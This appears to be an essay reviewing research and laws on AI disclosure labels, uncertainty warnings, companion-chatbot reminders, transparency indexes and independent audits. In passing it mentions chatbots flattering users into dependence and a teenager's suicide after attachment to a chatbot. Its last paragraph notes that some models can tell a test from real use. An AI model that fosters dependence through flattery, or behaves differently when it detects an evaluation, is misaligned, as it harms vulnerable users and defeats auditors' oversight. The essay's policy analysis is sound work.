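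Distrust doesn't always make people harder to influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Participants saw the message labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though more than nine in ten participants believed them. An accurate label can identify an argument's source without helping people judge whether the argument is sound.

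### Whether warnings reduce reliance on wrong answers

A warning inside an answer seems to work better than a general one beneath it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

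General disclaimers have a less obvious drawback. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic and estimation problems. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. Some saw advice with a disclaimer, some saw advice with the uncertain parts highlighted, and some saw advice that withheld the direct answer. These changes made people follow bad advice less often but generally didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

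A warning that reduces trust equally in right and wrong answers can leave people worse off. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and its user would get 50 right alone. A general warning persuades her to reject ten of its answers at random and use her own judgement instead. She can expect 72 correct answers among the 90 she accepts and five among the other ten, a total of 77, which is three fewer than if she had accepted them all. The warning would still be worthwhile if it made her check the few questions where a mistake could injure someone.

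Developers would do more good by having the chatbot express doubt only when it is likely to be wrong than by adding a line of text. This takes much more work, because the model has to estimate its own reliability. It could also be unpopular. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, answers that expressed doubt made people less confident in the system, so a developer that trained on approval ratings might remove the warnings that helped users most.

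### Reminders for people who are attached to a chatbot

The theory behind New York's three-hourly notice is that people become too attached to a chatbot because they forget it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that many attached users already know this, and that some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Reminding a lonely person that her only confidant isn't a person could make her feel lonelier.

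*Too human and not human enough* (2022), an earlier study by Laestadius and colleagues, reported something similar from 582 posts in a Replika forum. Some users felt that their companion had needs and emotions they had to look after. People could feel this responsibility while knowing that the companion was software, so telling them it was software would not have helped.

A message above every chat reminded Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager who killed himself after falling in love with a chatbot, that everything the characters said was made up, according to the New York Times article *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (Roose, 2024). His death shows that a clear and permanent notice can fail in the kind of case that led lawmakers to require one, though reminders may have helped other users whom nobody wrote about.

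The argument that reminders could cause harm is less certain than the argument that they may do little. The 2026 article reviews other research and did not test reminders. Its argument also concerns people who know what a chatbot is, whereas some people with delusions have come to believe that theirs is conscious. A reminder might help such a person early on, or they might take it as proof that the company is hiding the truth.

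Timing also limits the effect. OpenAI says fewer than 2% of teenagers on ChatGPT spent over three hours at a stretch. If teenagers use companion apps in much the same way, nearly all of them would never see New York's repeated reminder. China's rule reaches more people because it applies after two hours, and its reminder to take a break is useful even to someone who already knows the chatbot is a machine.

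A trial could settle much of this, but states are now requiring reminders for millions of people without results from one. Researchers could randomly assign users of a companion app to see a reminder that it isn't human, a suggestion to take a break, a suggestion to contact a friend, or nothing, and measure their loneliness and app use over several months. They would have to watch for distress throughout, because a badly timed reminder could hurt the people who might benefit most.

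### Whether disclosure has changed what developers do

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades AI developers on how much they reveal about their models. Its 100 indicators cover subjects such as training data, tests and how people use the products. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in May 2024. By then, developers had revealed information they had previously kept private, partly because the researchers asked them to submit reports.

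The gain didn't last, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 40. Some of the fall reflects tougher indicators and a different group of companies, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if the ranking had real power over developers, it should have kept them publishing. Companies were especially secretive about their products' use and effects, which is what customers would most need to know.

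A higher score wouldn't have meant a safer product anyway, because a developer can earn a point by publishing the results of a test it already runs, even if they are terrible. The index could still lead to safer products if a published result embarrassed a developer into fixing something, but there seems to be no documented case of this.

It is also hard to credit the notice laws with changing chatbots. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, after New York passed its companion law but before the law took effect. The company may have been preparing for the law, but it was also worried about vulnerable users that summer. Its reminder suggested a break, whereas New York requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human.

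The change was clearer in China, where ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customizable human-like agents as the July rules approached (South China Morning Post, 2026, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). Users had presumably liked these agents, so the law explains the decision better than demand does. But the rules restrict what companion products can do as well as requiring disclosure. The restrictions probably mattered more, since a company is unlikely to withdraw a product just to avoid adding a notice.

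Developers have also tried to influence the rules. The July 2025 draft of SB 243 would have required reminders every three hours for all users and discouraged features designed to increase engagement, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier analysis from the California Legislature also described regular independent audits and noted that an industry coalition opposed the bill. The final law left out the audits and the limits on engagement features, and required repeated reminders only for users known to be minors. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that in other states, technology companies have tried to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

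In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to reveal their training data, calling the data a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company may be right that the information is valuable to rivals. Its lawsuit suggests that developers take disclosure seriously when it would reveal something competitors could use. They have had less reason to fight requirements to tell users that a chatbot isn't human.

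After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The attack explains this request better than customer demand does, and OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want rivals to bear the same costs. The request went beyond disclosure because it would require companies to look for problems as well as report them.

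### Crisis protocols, limits on use and audits

Some duties protect users who never read a notice. New York and California both require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. The procedure applies even if the user doesn't know the law exists, hasn't compared products or isn't thinking clearly.

But a company can have a procedure that works badly. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, according to Mondaq. If two companies each reported 10,000 referrals, but one had 12,000 users in crisis and the other had 100,000, the reports wouldn't show that the first did far better. Regulators would also need an estimate of how many users should have been referred, or a test like the one Common Sense Media ran on ChatGPT for Teens.

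California went further on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Companion chatbot companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The default settings for children turn off push notifications and, for most children, memory of earlier conversations. They also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*).

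These limits take effect long before New York's second notice would appear, and they work even on a teenager who would have ignored it. They also restrict children who use a companion chatbot without any problem. A disclosure rule leaves those users free to decide for themselves. That is the best argument for disclosure when the users are adults, but it is weaker for a 13-year-old, and weaker still when the harm falls on a third party, who doesn't get to decide.

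China's rules try to control flattery directly. Just Security reports that Article 8 bars providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that make users dependent or damage their real relationships. Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and take emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. These rules protect users from a harm they seldom complain about. But "excessively" is vague, so a regulator could punish a warm chatbot that helps people or overlook a manipulative one.

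Audits don't depend on users paying attention or on taking the company's word. Adam's Law is the first in the United States to require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. An auditor could set up teen accounts, hold long conversations and check whether parents received alerts. To study dangers to third parties, an auditor could examine how a developer tests its agents, since customers cannot see that testing.

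Whether audits work depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

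An AI auditor who depends on a developer for future work could face the same temptation as the auditors those factories hired. Chatbots are also harder to measure than smoke, because clinicians often disagree about what counts as a good answer and some models can distinguish a test from real use. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. To get reliable audits, a state would have to hire people whose skills developers also want and give them access to the models before customers have it.
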